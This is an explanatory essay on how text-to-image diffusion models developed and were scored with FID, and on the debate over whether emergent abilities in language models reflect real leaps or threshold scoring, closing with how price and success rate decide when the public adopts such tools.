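To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise. The network predicts the noise in it, and the program removes a little of that predicted noise. The program repeats both steps on the slightly cleaner result, often a hundred times or more. Small steps matter because the same noise could have come from many different pictures. A network that had to remove all the noise at once would produce something like the average of those pictures, which is a blur.

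*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) introduced the practical version and reported that the simple loss above gave better pictures than the mathematically stricter one it replaced. Its model made better small pictures than most systems of the time, but it did not take captions as input.

Researchers can give the network a caption as an extra input, but the pictures then tend to follow it only loosely. In 2021, Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans proposed a remedy called classifier-free guidance. During training, the program sometimes leaves the caption out, so the network learns to predict the noise both with and without it. During generation, the program makes both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

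*guided prediction = prediction without caption + s × (prediction with caption − prediction without caption)*

Suppose the network predicts 0.2 for one pixel without the caption and 0.3 with it. At *s* = 1 the result is still 0.3, and at *s* = 3 it is 0.5. Raising *s* makes the pictures fit the caption better and look more realistic, but it also makes them more alike.

### GLIDE and latent diffusion, December 2021

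Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI combined these parts in GLIDE, a guided diffusion model. They trained it on DALL-E's data, with about the same training compute and less than a third as many adjustable numbers. Raters found GLIDE's pictures more realistic than DALL-E's 87 percent of the time, even after CLIP had chosen DALL-E's best attempts. More hardware can't explain this improvement, though it had helped AlphaGo a great deal.

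The team also tried steering the diffusion model with CLIP. The resulting pictures got excellent CLIP scores, but people judged pictures made with classifier-free guidance to be more realistic and closer to the caption. Nichol and colleagues suspected that CLIP steering exploited errors in CLIP. Music researchers have the same problem when they train a generator using the model that will later score it.

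GLIDE still failed on odd requests such as a cat with eight legs or a car with triangular wheels. It also needed a lot of computation, because it worked on pixels directly. It first made a picture 64 pixels wide, then used a second diffusion model to enlarge it to 256. The whole process took 15 seconds on a powerful graphics chip.

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) reduced the computation that diffusion models need. Most of the data in a photograph records fine detail that people barely notice, yet a diffusion model that works on pixels has to process all of it at every step. The paper's text-to-image model instead ran the whole diffusion process on a compressed version of the picture, a grid eight times smaller on each side, and turned the result back into pixels in a single pass. In a test with one graphics chip and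 equal numbers of training steps, this much compression gave far better pictures than working on pixels, but compressing 32 times on each side lost too much information.

The model took in the caption through cross-attention, which lets each part of the picture draw on different words. The remaining weakness was precision, since the compressor could not restore every fine detail.

### DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion

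OpenAI's DALL-E 2, from April 2022, used CLIP inside the generator. According to *Image Generation Models* (2026), this CLIP had trained on roughly 650 million captioned pictures. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, split the work into two stages:

*P(picture | caption) = P(picture | CLIP numbers, caption) × P(CLIP numbers | caption)*

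In DALL-E 2, one model turns the caption into the CLIP numbers that a suitable picture would have, and a diffusion model then makes a picture with those numbers. Two more diffusion models enlarge it from 64 pixels wide to 1,024. Raters found DALL-E 2's sets of pictures more diverse than GLIDE's in 70.5 percent of comparisons, but did not find its pictures more realistic.

DALL-E 2 also inherited CLIP's weaknesses. The numbers CLIP uses to represent a picture seem to capture that it contains cubes and the colours red and blue, but not which cube is which colour. DALL-E 2 was worse than GLIDE at putting a red cube on top of a blue one. It also garbled a sign meant to read "deep learning".

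Google's Imagen, published in May, had a simpler design. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, processed captions with T5-XXL, a large language model trained only on text. A larger language model improved the pictures more than a larger image network did. The team also found that strong guidance produced garish colours because it pushed pixel values beyond the range used in training, and that rescaling the values at each step largely fixed this.

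Raters who saw an Imagen picture beside a real photograph chose Imagen's as more realistic 39.5 percent of the time. They would have chosen it about 50 percent of the time if they couldn't tell the difference. The figure rose to 43.9 percent when captions that mentioned people were excluded, so depicting people seems to have been one of Imagen's weak points.

A month later, Google's Parti returned to DALL-E's approach of predicting image tokens, with a better compressor and 20 billion adjustable numbers. It scored about as well as Imagen on the standard measure, so diffusion was evidently not the only way to make realistic pictures.

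Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, was a latent diffusion model with CLIP's text network and far more training. The main difference was that it could run on a home computer with a good graphics card. It still garbled words and drew hands with too many fingers.

### The score

The usual score for these systems is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, on which researchers later modelled the Fréchet Audio Distance. They run a large set of real pictures and a large set of generated ones, usually 30,000, through Inception, a network trained to recognize objects. For each picture, they keep the list of 2,048 numbers that Inception computes just before naming the object. Then they compare the two sets with the same formula as for the audio distance. If Inception gave only one number per picture, that formula would reduce to

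*FID = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²*

where μ is a set's average and σ its standard deviation. A generator therefore gets a worse score if its pictures are wrong on average or if they vary too much or too little. Lower is better.

The systems in the table made pictures for MS-COCO captions without having trained on that dataset, which researchers call a zero-shot test. The scores for LAFITE and latent diffusion come from Rombach and colleagues, and the rest come from Yu and colleagues.

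| System | Paper | Zero-shot FID |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E | February 2021 | about 28 |
| CogView | May 2021 | 27.1 |
| LAFITE | November 2021 | 26.94 |
| GLIDE | December 2021 | 12.24 |
| Latent diffusion | December 2021 | 12.63 |
| DALL-E 2 | April 2022 | 10.39 |
| Imagen | May 2022 | 7.27 |
| Parti | June 2022 | 7.23 |

For comparison, a random set of real photographs from MS-COCO's training data scores 2.47.

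### Was 2022 a jump?

The large drop in the best score came between LAFITE and GLIDE. In the nine months from DALL-E to LAFITE, the best score improved by about 1.1 points, or 1.4 points a year. At that rate, it would have reached about 26.8 by December 2021. GLIDE scored 14.6 points better than that, or about ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

That figure is too uncertain to rely on, because the trend covers only nine months and DALL-E's score is approximate.

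If DALL-E's true score was 27.5, the jump equaled about twenty years of progress, and if it was 28.5, about seven. The trend for GANs trained on MS-COCO itself covers a longer period. Their best score fell from 35.49 in November 2017 to 9.33 in January 2021, or about 8 points a year. At that rate, GLIDE's lead equaled less than two years of progress.

There was no jump in 2022. The score improved by 5 points in the six months from GLIDE to Parti, only slightly faster than the GANs had improved.

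Guidance, which changes how a model generates pictures, probably accounts for much of the December drop. Rombach and colleagues found that the same latent diffusion model scored 23.31 without guidance and 12.63 with it.

XMC-GAN's score of 9.33 shows how misleading FID can be. It was better than GLIDE's or DALL-E 2's, and none of the zero-shot systems in the table beat it until Imagen, sixteen months later. Yet when Yu and colleagues showed raters pictures from XMC-GAN and Parti, whose scores are only about 2 points apart, the raters found Parti's more realistic 91.7 percent of the time. XMC-GAN had trained on the same kind of photographs that researchers used to score it, so its pictures could match them statistically without looking realistic.

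Real photographs can also get a bad FID score. Yu and colleagues matched each caption with the closest photograph from Parti's training data. The photographs scored 17.97, much worse than GLIDE, although raters found them slightly more realistic than Parti's pictures. The search often returned the same photograph for similar captions, and FID penalizes the lack of variety.

FID also depends on the system's settings. GLIDE got its best FID with guidance at 1.5, but its developers used 3.0 when they asked people to judge the pictures. Researchers also prepare the real photographs differently. Most earlier work squeezed them into a square, whereas DALL-E's and GLIDE's developers cropped them. Published figures for a single system can also disagree. Saharia and colleagues list DALL-E at 17.89, not 28, which shrinks GLIDE's improvement over DALL-E from about 15 points to less than 6.

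The human ratings are better evidence that something changed in December 2021. Raters compared GLIDE directly with DALL-E and strongly favoured GLIDE. But we can't tell from their ratings how many years of progress the improvement represents, because nobody ran the same comparison on a long series of earlier systems.

### When the public could use them

OpenAI never opened the original DALL-E to the public. It released only a small version of GLIDE, after removing pictures of people from the training data. During 2021, anyone comfortable running code could use the hobbyists' CLIP tools, but the results were more dreamlike than realistic.

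OpenAI showed DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and kept a waiting list until late September. Midjourney, a generator from a small independent company, opened to everyone in July. Stable Diffusion followed on 22 August, eight months after the latent diffusion paper, and spread quickly because people could download and modify it. Google did not open Imagen or Parti to the general public that year.

People who followed only finished products therefore saw very little for eighteen months after DALL-E's announcement, then got access to three capable generators in less than three months. They saw the improvements of December 2021 and spring 2022 all at once.

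### From 2022 to 2026

Later developers replaced most of the parts but kept the general plan. Early diffusion models used a U-Net, a network that shrinks the picture in stages and then enlarges it again. In December 2022, William Peebles and Saining Xie replaced the U-Net with a transformer, which cuts the compressed picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Larger versions reliably made better pictures, which gave developers a reason to spend more on training.

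Many newer systems also use flow matching, which simplifies the diffusion process. The program mixes picture and noise along a straight line:

*mixture = (1 − t) × picture + t × noise*

The network learns to predict the direction of that line, noise minus picture, and generation follows it backwards from *t* = 1 to *t* = 0. Straighter paths need fewer steps. Stable Diffusion 3 (2024) combined flow matching with a transformer and a T5 language model for the captions. With the language model removed, raters found the pictures just as attractive, but the lettering was noticeably worse.

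Developers also began to train image generators on human preferences, as music developers did. This improves composition and general appeal, but it can give a generator a recognizable house style.

In March 2025, OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o, one of its main language models. Like the first DALL-E, it predicts images piece by piece instead of starting from noise. Because the same model handles the conversation and the picture, it can use what the user said earlier and follow long instructions.

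These changes have reduced some well-known faults more than others. Hands were difficult because fingers bend and overlap. Fingers also take up little of the picture, so an extra one adds little to a loss averaged over every pixel. By 2025, the leading generators usually drew hands correctly. Lettering has improved even more. GPT-4o could produce a legible menu, although OpenAI warned that it struggled with small, dense text and with non-Latin alphabets. Google's Nano Banana Pro, released in November 2025, could write whole paragraphs in several languages.

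Counting has improved more slowly. In 2022, Parti could reliably draw up to seven objects of one kind. Asked for ten red apples, it drew 8, 10, 9, 9, 9, 8, 11 and 6 in its eight best pictures. It almost always failed when a caption gave numbers for two kinds of object, and it often drew bananas on a plate that was supposed to have none. OpenAI said that GPT-4o could handle 10 to 20 different objects in one picture, but drawing exactly 14 identical objects is a different task. WordsEye could draw exact numbers of objects in 2001 because it placed each one separately.

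## Why test scores can leap while models improve steadily

When the image generator Parti made eight pictures of ten red apples, only one had the right number. On a test that accepts only exact counts, Parti would score 12.5 percent. But the pictures were off by just 1.5 apples on average, so a slightly better image generator could have scored far higher. A score that gives no credit for close answers is a threshold score. Threshold scores are central to a dispute about language models that began in 2022, when researchers noticed that large models could do things that smaller ones apparently couldn't do at all.

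### The emergent abilities of 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected examples of emergent abilities from earlier papers. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend among the smaller models. On a graph, the score stays close to random guessing as models grow, then rises well above it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) counts 137 abilities in the 2022 collection.

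Three-digit addition is one of the best-known examples of scores leaping while loss falls smoothly as models grow. In figures that Berti and colleagues take from a 2022 paper by Deep Ganguli and others, a model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) got 1 percent of sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 percent, and one with 175 billion got 80 percent.

Another example is a test called Word in Context, in which a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing in the standard comparison. Its developers suspected that its design was the problem and suggested a different kind of model. Google's PaLM, which had broadly the same design but 540 billion parameters, later did better than guessing.

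The dispute that began with these models still affects how much warning we can expect of new abilities, even though the models are long obsolete and today's best models add three-digit numbers easily.

People often treat three claims about an emergent ability as one: that the score jumped, that the model's learning jumped, and that nobody could have predicted the jump. A graph of scores against model size can show that the score jumped from one size to the next, but not how many years the jump took. To show that learning jumped, researchers also have to rule out the scoring rule as the cause. Even if nobody predicted a jump, better measurements might have made it predictable.

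### The arithmetic of threshold scores

Suppose an answer takes *L* steps, such as writing the digits of a sum, and a model gets each step right with probability *p*. If mistakes are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is

*score = p × p × … × p = pᴸ*

With ten steps, a model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time gets 11 percent of whole answers right. Raising step accuracy to 90 percent lifts the score to 35 percent, and raising it to 98 percent lifts the score to 82 percent. An improvement of 18 percentage points on each step therefore raises the score by 71 points.

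The same small improvement in *p*, the chance of getting each step right, raises the score more when *p* is already high. On a ten-step task, an extra percentage point on each step adds only about 0.02 points to the score when *p* is near 0.5, 1.3 points when it is near 0.8, and more than 8 points when it is near 0.98. Progress therefore goes almost unnoticed for a long time and then looks dramatic, and this effect is stronger on longer tasks.

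| Chance of getting each step right | 1 step | 4 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 6% | 0.1% | almost 0 |
| 80% | 80% | 41% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 90% | 66% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 98% | 98% | 92% | 82% | 36% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99% | 95% |

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, connected this arithmetic to scaling laws. Suppose a model's loss on each token falls smoothly with its number of parameters *N*:

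*loss = (N/c)ᵅ*

where *c* is a constant and *α* is negative. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the chance of getting a token right is e^(−loss), so the chance of getting all *L* tokens right is

*score ≈ e^(−L × (N/c)ᵅ)*

If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, its chance of getting all *L* tokens of an answer right is about *pᴸ*. For large *L*, this chance stays near zero across a wide range of model sizes and then climbs steeply, even though the loss doesn't change suddenly. The average number of wrong tokens, about *L* × (1 − *p*), falls steadily. For a ten-token answer, it is two at *p* = 0.80, one at 0.90 and 0.2 at 0.98.

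The old addition scores fit this account reasonably well. If each sum has three digits and each digit is a separate step, scores of 1, 8 and 80 percent correspond to getting 22, 43 and 93 percent of digits right. The second model was about twice the size of the first, and the third was about 13 times the size of the second. Per tenfold increase in size, accuracy on each digit therefore rose by about 64 percentage points between the first two models and about 44 between the second and third, so by this measure progress slowed during the apparent leap from 8 to 80 percent.

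This is only a rough check, because some of the sums have four digits, carrying a one makes mistakes in neighbouring digits depend on each other, and three models are too few to establish a trend. The rise also looks more abrupt than it would with several models between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

### Changing the score

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by scoring the same answers in different ways. They had four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. When they counted only exact answers, scores on the longer answers rose sharply with model size. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct an answer. By this measure, the models improved gradually.

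They also tested the models on more questions. A model that answers correctly once in 1,000 attempts will score zero on about nine out of ten 100-question tests, so researchers may conclude that it can't do the task. On the larger test, even the smallest GPT-3 model did better than chance, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as *pᴸ* predicts.

Next, they looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. At most five of its 39 preferred scoring methods ever showed signs of emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had labelled by hand, over 92 percent appeared under just two methods, exact match and multiple-choice grading. That figure alone is weak evidence that the scoring methods cause the leaps, because these are two of the most common ways to score a language model and many real leaps would appear under them too. But BIG-Bench often scores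 one task in several ways, and the other methods mostly showed no leap.

Multiple-choice questions have only one step, so a threshold, rather than *pᴸ*, can explain a leap in the score. A model gets a question right only when it gives the right option the highest probability. If that probability rises from 30 to 34 percent while the most likely wrong option stays at 32 percent, the answer changes from wrong to right. When this happens on many questions at similar model sizes, the score leaps.

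The Brier score avoids this problem by measuring the squared error in the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers. Schaeffer and colleagues used it to rescore Google's LaMDA models on tasks where the models had shown emergent abilities, and the leaps disappeared. But Berti and colleagues count only three such tasks.

Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created emergent abilities in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress photographs and restore them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but when they counted the photographs restored with an error below a chosen cutoff, the count leapt. They got a similar leap in handwriting recognition by giving credit only when a network identified several characters in a row correctly. These experiments show that a scoring rule can produce a leap, but not which leaps in language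 models were produced this way.

Some leaps may also be due to chance. BIG-Bench's tasks, scoring methods and model families can be combined to make nearly 90,000 graphs, and a few of those would probably show a sudden jump even if the models were improving steadily.

Wei and colleagues had considered the same explanation a year earlier. They warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual improvement, and found that on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, loss improved even in small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, partly because abilities also emerged on tasks that required only a single choice. Multiple-choice scoring also has thresholds, which partly answers that objection. Schaeffer and colleagues said they weren't ruling out emergent abilities in general.

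A leap in a threshold score can matter a lot to users, even if the model improved gradually. A calculator that gets nine digits out of ten right is useless for accounting, and a program with one faulty line may not run. A company deciding whether to use a model therefore needs to know how often the whole answer is right. To predict how the next model will perform, researchers need a score that gives credit for partial progress.

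### Disputes about partial credit

Berti and colleagues object that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. The correct answer to 4237 + 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 has one digit wrong, but its answer is off by 7,000. Edit distance is therefore a seriously flawed measure of how useful an answer is. But Schaeffer and colleagues were asking whether models got parts of a sum right before they could get all of it right, and the number of correct digits is relevant to that.

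Another complaint is that the graph of results from the larger samples uses a logarithmic scale, on which a rise from 10 to 100 percent takes up the same space as one from 0.1 to 1 percent. Berti and colleagues are right that the rise is still large on an ordinary scale, but the formula *pᴸ* predicts such a rise, so it doesn't count against the formula. A better criticism is that Schaeffer and colleagues judged the match between their formula and the data by eye.

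Berti and colleagues also question how the BIG-Bench analysis identified emergent abilities. It used a number that compares the total change in a score with the typical change from one model to the next:

*emergence score = (highest score − lowest score) ÷ √(median of the squared steps)*

The emergence score is the gap between the best and worst results divided by the median step from one model size to the next. It is negative if the best result comes from a smaller model than the worst. According to Berti and colleagues, Schaeffer and colleagues required a score above 100. Suppose four models of increasing size score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent. The steps are 5, 10 and 70 points, so the median step is 10 and the emergence score is 85 ÷ 10 = 8.5. Most people would call the last step a leap, but 8.5 is far below the threshold of 100.

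The survey suggests that values between 20 and 100 might also qualify, although its own example is below 20. A lower cutoff would probably add scoring methods to the five that showed signs of emergence, but it wouldn't change the 92 percent figure, because that came from Wei's hand-labelled list.

A few abilities seem to leap even when models get partial credit. The survey lists a form of arithmetic, questions about chemical elements, transliteration from phonetic symbols, and translation from French to English. The translation evidence is weaker than it looks because it relies on BLEU, a score based on how many short phrases a translation shares with a human one. BLEU multiplies the match rates for phrases of one to four words, so a translation with no matching four-word phrase can score zero even if most of its words are right. Schaeffer and colleagues found in simulations that a small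 change in the error rate could change BLEU sharply.

Averages can hide gradual change too. In a 2024 study described by Berti and colleagues, Tung-Yu Wu and Pei-Yu Lo sorted test questions by difficulty. As models grew, they first got worse at the hard questions and then better. On easy questions they improved, slipped, and improved again. For a while the two trends cancelled out, so the overall score barely moved. When both turned upwards, the score rose suddenly.

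### Loss thresholds

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by loss instead of size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to three trillion tokens, and tested them on twelve English and Chinese benchmarks about every 43 billion tokens. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size.

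Model size is a misleading guide to when an ability appears, because a small model that trains for longer can reach the same loss as a large one, and with it the same ability. For example, Meta's LLaMA-13B was trained on more and better-filtered text than the much larger GPT-3, and beat it on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects.

On eight of the twelve benchmarks, the models improved from the beginning. On the other four (two collections of exam questions and two sets of mathematical word problems), they did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. Twenty-eight smaller models that Du and colleagues trained on no more than 500 billion tokens stayed close to guessing on all four.

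Du and colleagues then rescored the exams, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, using a measure without a threshold: the probability that the model gave to the right option. This score also began to rise only when the loss fell to about 2.2.

The Brier score did improve earlier, but apparently not because the models were learning the answers. With four options, a model that gives each a probability of 25 percent has a Brier score of

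*(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × (0.25)² = 0.75*

A model that confidently picks wrong answers has a Brier score worse than 0.75, so its score can improve to 0.75 just because the model becomes less confident. Before the models reached the loss threshold, their Brier scores got no better than 0.75.

This is good evidence, at least for the exams, that the scoring rule doesn't explain every emergent ability. Du and colleagues didn't rescore the word problems in the same way. But in their results, a model whose loss is just below 2.2 does only slightly better than guessing, and performance climbs gradually from there. The main difficulty is predicting the rise, because someone who saw only the flat part of the curve would have no reason to expect it to turn upwards.

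The threshold of 2.2 applies only to their training text and their way of splitting it into tokens. Loss can also fail to predict test scores when the training data changes. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Elhady and colleagues, who continued training two copies of the language model Llama 2 to teach it Basque. One copy saw only Basque text, while the other also saw some English. Both reached nearly the same loss on Basque, but only the copy that saw English improved suddenly on Basque multiple-choice tests, gaining eight points between training steps 2,000 and 4,000. The other copy had quickly lost much of its ability to learn from examples in a prompt, and its loss on Basque text didn't reflect this.

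### Runs that either succeed or fail

Most graphs of emergent abilities show one model of each size. But training starts from random parameter values and uses examples in a random order, so two runs with the same design and data can turn out differently. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small models to see how much this randomness matters.

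Zhao and colleagues trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 models of each size on this task and 250 of each size on a similar counting task. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that could handle the longer problems and one that mostly couldn't, with few in between.

Suppose 10 percent of training runs produce a model with a certain ability at one model size, 30 percent at the next, then 60 percent and 90 percent. A laboratory that trains one model of each size might get two failures followed by two successes, and conclude that the ability emerges at the third size. Another might be lucky and find it at the second. Both see a leap, although the chance of success rises gradually with size.

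The runs still formed two groups when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a measure that is sensitive to a single mistake but has no threshold. Exact-match scoring therefore does not fully explain the split. The average across runs changed more smoothly than the most common result, which leapt at a certain size.

There was also a real minimum model size. Among models with different numbers of layers, very successful runs first appeared at three layers. One-layer models never managed the longer sums, however wide they were, even though they perfectly added numbers of the lengths they had trained on. The most common result improved sharply only in models larger than this minimum. A single series of models could therefore make it seem that the ability requires a much larger model than it does.

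Training large language models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5, an existing model with half a billion parameters, and replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random values. They trained 80 such copies on each of several mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. When the questions made up 5 percent of the data, most copies scored near zero because they didn't produce a valid answer. At 10 percent, some still scored near zero while others reached at least 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. When the questions made up more than 20 percent of the data, every copy scored around 25 percent or better.

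Much of what the models learned abruptly was how to answer a multiple-choice question in the required form. A leap in exam scores therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model has suddenly learned the material the exam covers.

### Sharp thresholds in training data

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* that the mixture of training data can also make learning abrupt. They wrote short biographies of 320,000 invented people, with details such as each person's birthplace and employer, and mixed them with ordinary web text. They trained models with 14 to 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens of this mixture and tested how many of the details each model could recall.

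When models were trained on a mixture of biographies and other data, small models recalled almost nothing from the biographies. Above a certain size, accuracy rose rapidly to more than 60 percent. The share of biographies in the mixture had a similar effect. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 25 percent of the data or less, and improved steadily once the share passed 30 percent. Longer training didn't remove this threshold. At a share of 20 percent, the same model still recalled almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

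Gu and colleagues explain this as competition for limited space. A model can store only so much information, and training favours whatever use of that space reduces the total loss most. If biographies are rare, a small model reduces its loss more by storing patterns from web text. A larger model has already learned the most useful of those patterns, so storing more of them brings smaller gains, and eventually biographies become the better use of extra space. Since all the biographies are equally common, they become worth learning at about the same model size, and the model begins to memorize them in large numbers.

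The argument can be put into an equation. Let *M* be the model's capacity, and suppose its loss on web text is *A/Mᵅ + C*, where *A*, *α* and *C* are positive constants. An extra unit of capacity reduces that loss by about *αA/M^(α+1)*. Spending the unit on biographies reduces the total loss by about *r × q*, where *r* is the share of biographies in the data and *q* is how often each fact appears within them. For a small *r*, the model starts to learn the biographies when these gains are equal:

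*r = αA ÷ (q × M^(α+1))*

A larger model can therefore learn from a smaller share. If *α* were 0.3, doubling a model's capacity would cut the share it needs by about 60 percent.

The thresholds also appeared when Gu and colleagues measured loss on the biographies, so exact-match scoring can't explain them. Here learning itself was abrupt, yet the researchers could predict where the threshold would be, and the predicted relationship between model size and threshold held for both the invented biographies and a set of real facts from Wikipedia. Similar thresholds appeared when models had to calculate the slope of a line. The largest models tested had only 6.9 billion parameters, though. Commercial developers also use far more varied data, in which different facts could become worth learning at different times.

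Combining results from many models can also make jumps at different thresholds look like a gradual change. According to Berti and colleagues, Kun Sun and Rong Wang (2025) analysed 1,186 language models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp leap with size on any of the twelve. Accuracy changed gradually, sometimes in waves, and on some of the harder benchmarks it fell among the largest models.

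This makes it unlikely that each of these abilities appears at the same size in every model, but it doesn't show that individual models learn gradually. The models in Sun and Wang's analysis had different training data and amounts of training, so their loss could differ even at the same size. If each model improved suddenly but at a different size, the average would still be smooth.

### Abrupt learning during training

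Sudden improvement can also occur within a single model as it trains. Power and colleagues described one form in 2022 and called it grokking. It often appears in small networks that learn modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of a clock, on which 9 + 5 = 2. A network trains on some of the possible sums and soon gets all of those right, but does no better than guessing on the rest. It seems to have memorized the answers. Much later in training, it quickly learns to solve the sums it wasn't trained on.

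Training accuracy gives no sign of the coming improvement because it is already perfect, but measurements inside such networks have shown progress before the score on new sums rises. One explanation is that a part of the network that memorizes answers competes with a part that computes them. The computing part develops slowly, and the score rises only when that part takes over.

Grokking in these small networks may not be a good model of what happens in large language models, which usually haven't come close to fitting all their training data. But Du and colleagues point out that a language model could fit one pattern in its data, such as numerical addition, while still fitting the rest poorly. It might then grok that pattern with little effect on its overall loss.

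Language models also abruptly learn to continue repeated patterns. They do this with induction heads, a type of attention head. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that let it use information from earlier tokens. If a story mentions Anna Kowalska and later uses the name Anna again, an induction head finds the earlier occurrence and raises the probability that Kowalska comes next.

This takes two heads working in sequence. In an early layer, a previous-token head adds to each token a record of the one before it, so the token for Kowalska records that it followed Anna. In a later layer, when the model reaches the second Anna, the induction head finds the token with that record and copies it. The induction head can't work until the previous-token head does, so the previous-token head is an internal precursor of the ability.

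Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, looked for this sequence in Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published copies saved throughout training. After 1.07 billion tokens, previous-token heads had already formed, with a score about ten times the starting level. The induction-head score was only 0.019, and repeating a random sequence barely helped the models predict it. By the next saved copies, at about 2.1 billion tokens, the induction-head score was 0.93. The models' loss on repeated sequences had fallen by 9.7 in natural-log units, equivalent to giving the right token about 16,000 times the probability.

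A change of that size in a continuous measure can't come from a scoring threshold. But the saved copies don't show how sudden the change was, because the measure could have leapt or climbed rapidly during the training between them.

### Whether anyone could have predicted it

The researchers who found the 2022 abilities could not reliably predict the model size at which the next one would appear. Better measurements might have helped predict some of them. If an ability takes ten steps, for example, researchers can measure accuracy on each step, *p*, in small models and extend that trend to a larger one. If they expect *p* to reach 0.95, the formula *pᴸ* gives a predicted score of about 60 percent, even if the small models get almost no whole answers right.

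The same arithmetic magnifies mistakes in the forecast. The score will be 48 percent if *p* turns out to be 0.93 and 74 percent if it turns out to be 0.97. If the chance of success varies from run to run, as Zhao and colleagues found, researchers also need to estimate how likely the next run is to succeed.

Training smaller models specifically on the task can give an earlier hint of a leap. Zhao and colleagues cite Charlie Snell and others, who found that some emergent abilities appear in smaller models with this training than without it. Wu and Lo used their separate curves for easy and hard questions to forecast leaps, and Berti and colleagues report that this worked better than fitting a single S-shaped curve. But their method needs existing results to sort the questions, so it may be less useful for a new task.

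Howe tried to predict exactly when induction would appear during training. He trained 30 small language models with the same design and data, varying only the random starting values and the order of the data. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the previous-token head always formed first. Models that formed this head earlier also tended to develop induction earlier (the rank correlation was 0.977, where 1 would mean an identical order). The median gap between the two was 975 steps, or about 15 percent of the time until induction appeared.

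A rule based on training loss had the same correlation but gave only 50 steps of warning, so in effect it detected induction as it was happening. To be useful, a forecast therefore has to come early as well as have a high correlation.

Howe used half of the models to set a 300-step range for when induction was likely to appear, and it appeared within that range in all 15 of the others. He then finalized the rule before training new models. The rule was right for all ten models with a wider design and for nine of ten that learned a different artificial language.

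To check for false alarms, Howe also trained models that couldn't learn induction, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. The rule gave no false alarms on these. But in another artificial language, where knowing the previous token was useful in itself, the precursor formed in all ten models that couldn't learn induction. Howe fixed this by also requiring an early improvement in the model's copying.

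The length of the warning also changed with the training settings. Halving the learning rate, which controls how far each training step shifts the parameters, more than doubled the gap between precursor and ability. Across 80 runs, a proportional rule worked better:

*time when induction appears ≈ 1.19 × time when the warning appears*

For example, if the warning appears at step 5,000, induction should appear at about step 5,950. Howe tested a range around this rule on five new models trained with a different learning rate, and induction appeared within that range in all five.

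In this case, an ability appeared abruptly but was still predictable. Howe was the sole author, and his own models had no more than two layers and learned artificial languages. He also knew from earlier work on induction heads which precursor to look for. A leading laboratory usually trains its largest model only once, so it can't compare that run with dozens of others, including some built to fail. Most of the abilities that laboratories want advance warning of have no known precursor.

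## How release, price and ease of use decide when the public notices

Researchers can see an ability coming, or use it for months, before anyone else hears of it. Most people don't follow loss curves or benchmarks, so they notice a system when they have access to it and it saves them money or trouble. A system that has improved steadily can reach that point suddenly.

### When a system becomes worth using

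Here is an illustrative example with invented figures. A small company needs simple pictures, and a freelance illustrator charges $20 for each. The company could use an image generator instead and keep trying until it gets a picture it can use. If every try has the same chance of success, the average cost is

*cost per acceptable output = cost of one try ÷ chance that it is acceptable*

Suppose a company can hire an illustrator for $20 a picture. An early image generator costs $1 a try, and 2 percent of its pictures are usable, so each usable picture takes 50 tries on average and costs $50. The company hires the illustrator. A later version costs $0.10 a try and half its pictures are usable, which brings the cost down to $0.20. The tenfold drop in price and the 25-fold rise in success rate together cut the cost 250-fold. If both improvements arrive in one release, the generator goes from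 costing two and a half times as much as the illustrator to costing a hundredth as much. The engineers may have made those gains gradually over a year, but the company has no reason to switch until the release.

An employee also has to check the pictures. If checking each one takes 50 cents' worth of time, the early generator costs $1.50 ÷ 0.02, or $75 per usable picture, and the later one costs $0.60 ÷ 0.5, or $1.20. For the later generator, the success rate matters much more than the price. Making it free would lower the cost per usable picture to $1.00, but making every picture acceptable would lower it to $0.60. When checking is slow, as it is with computer code, a cheap tool that is often wrong can cost more than doing the work by hand.

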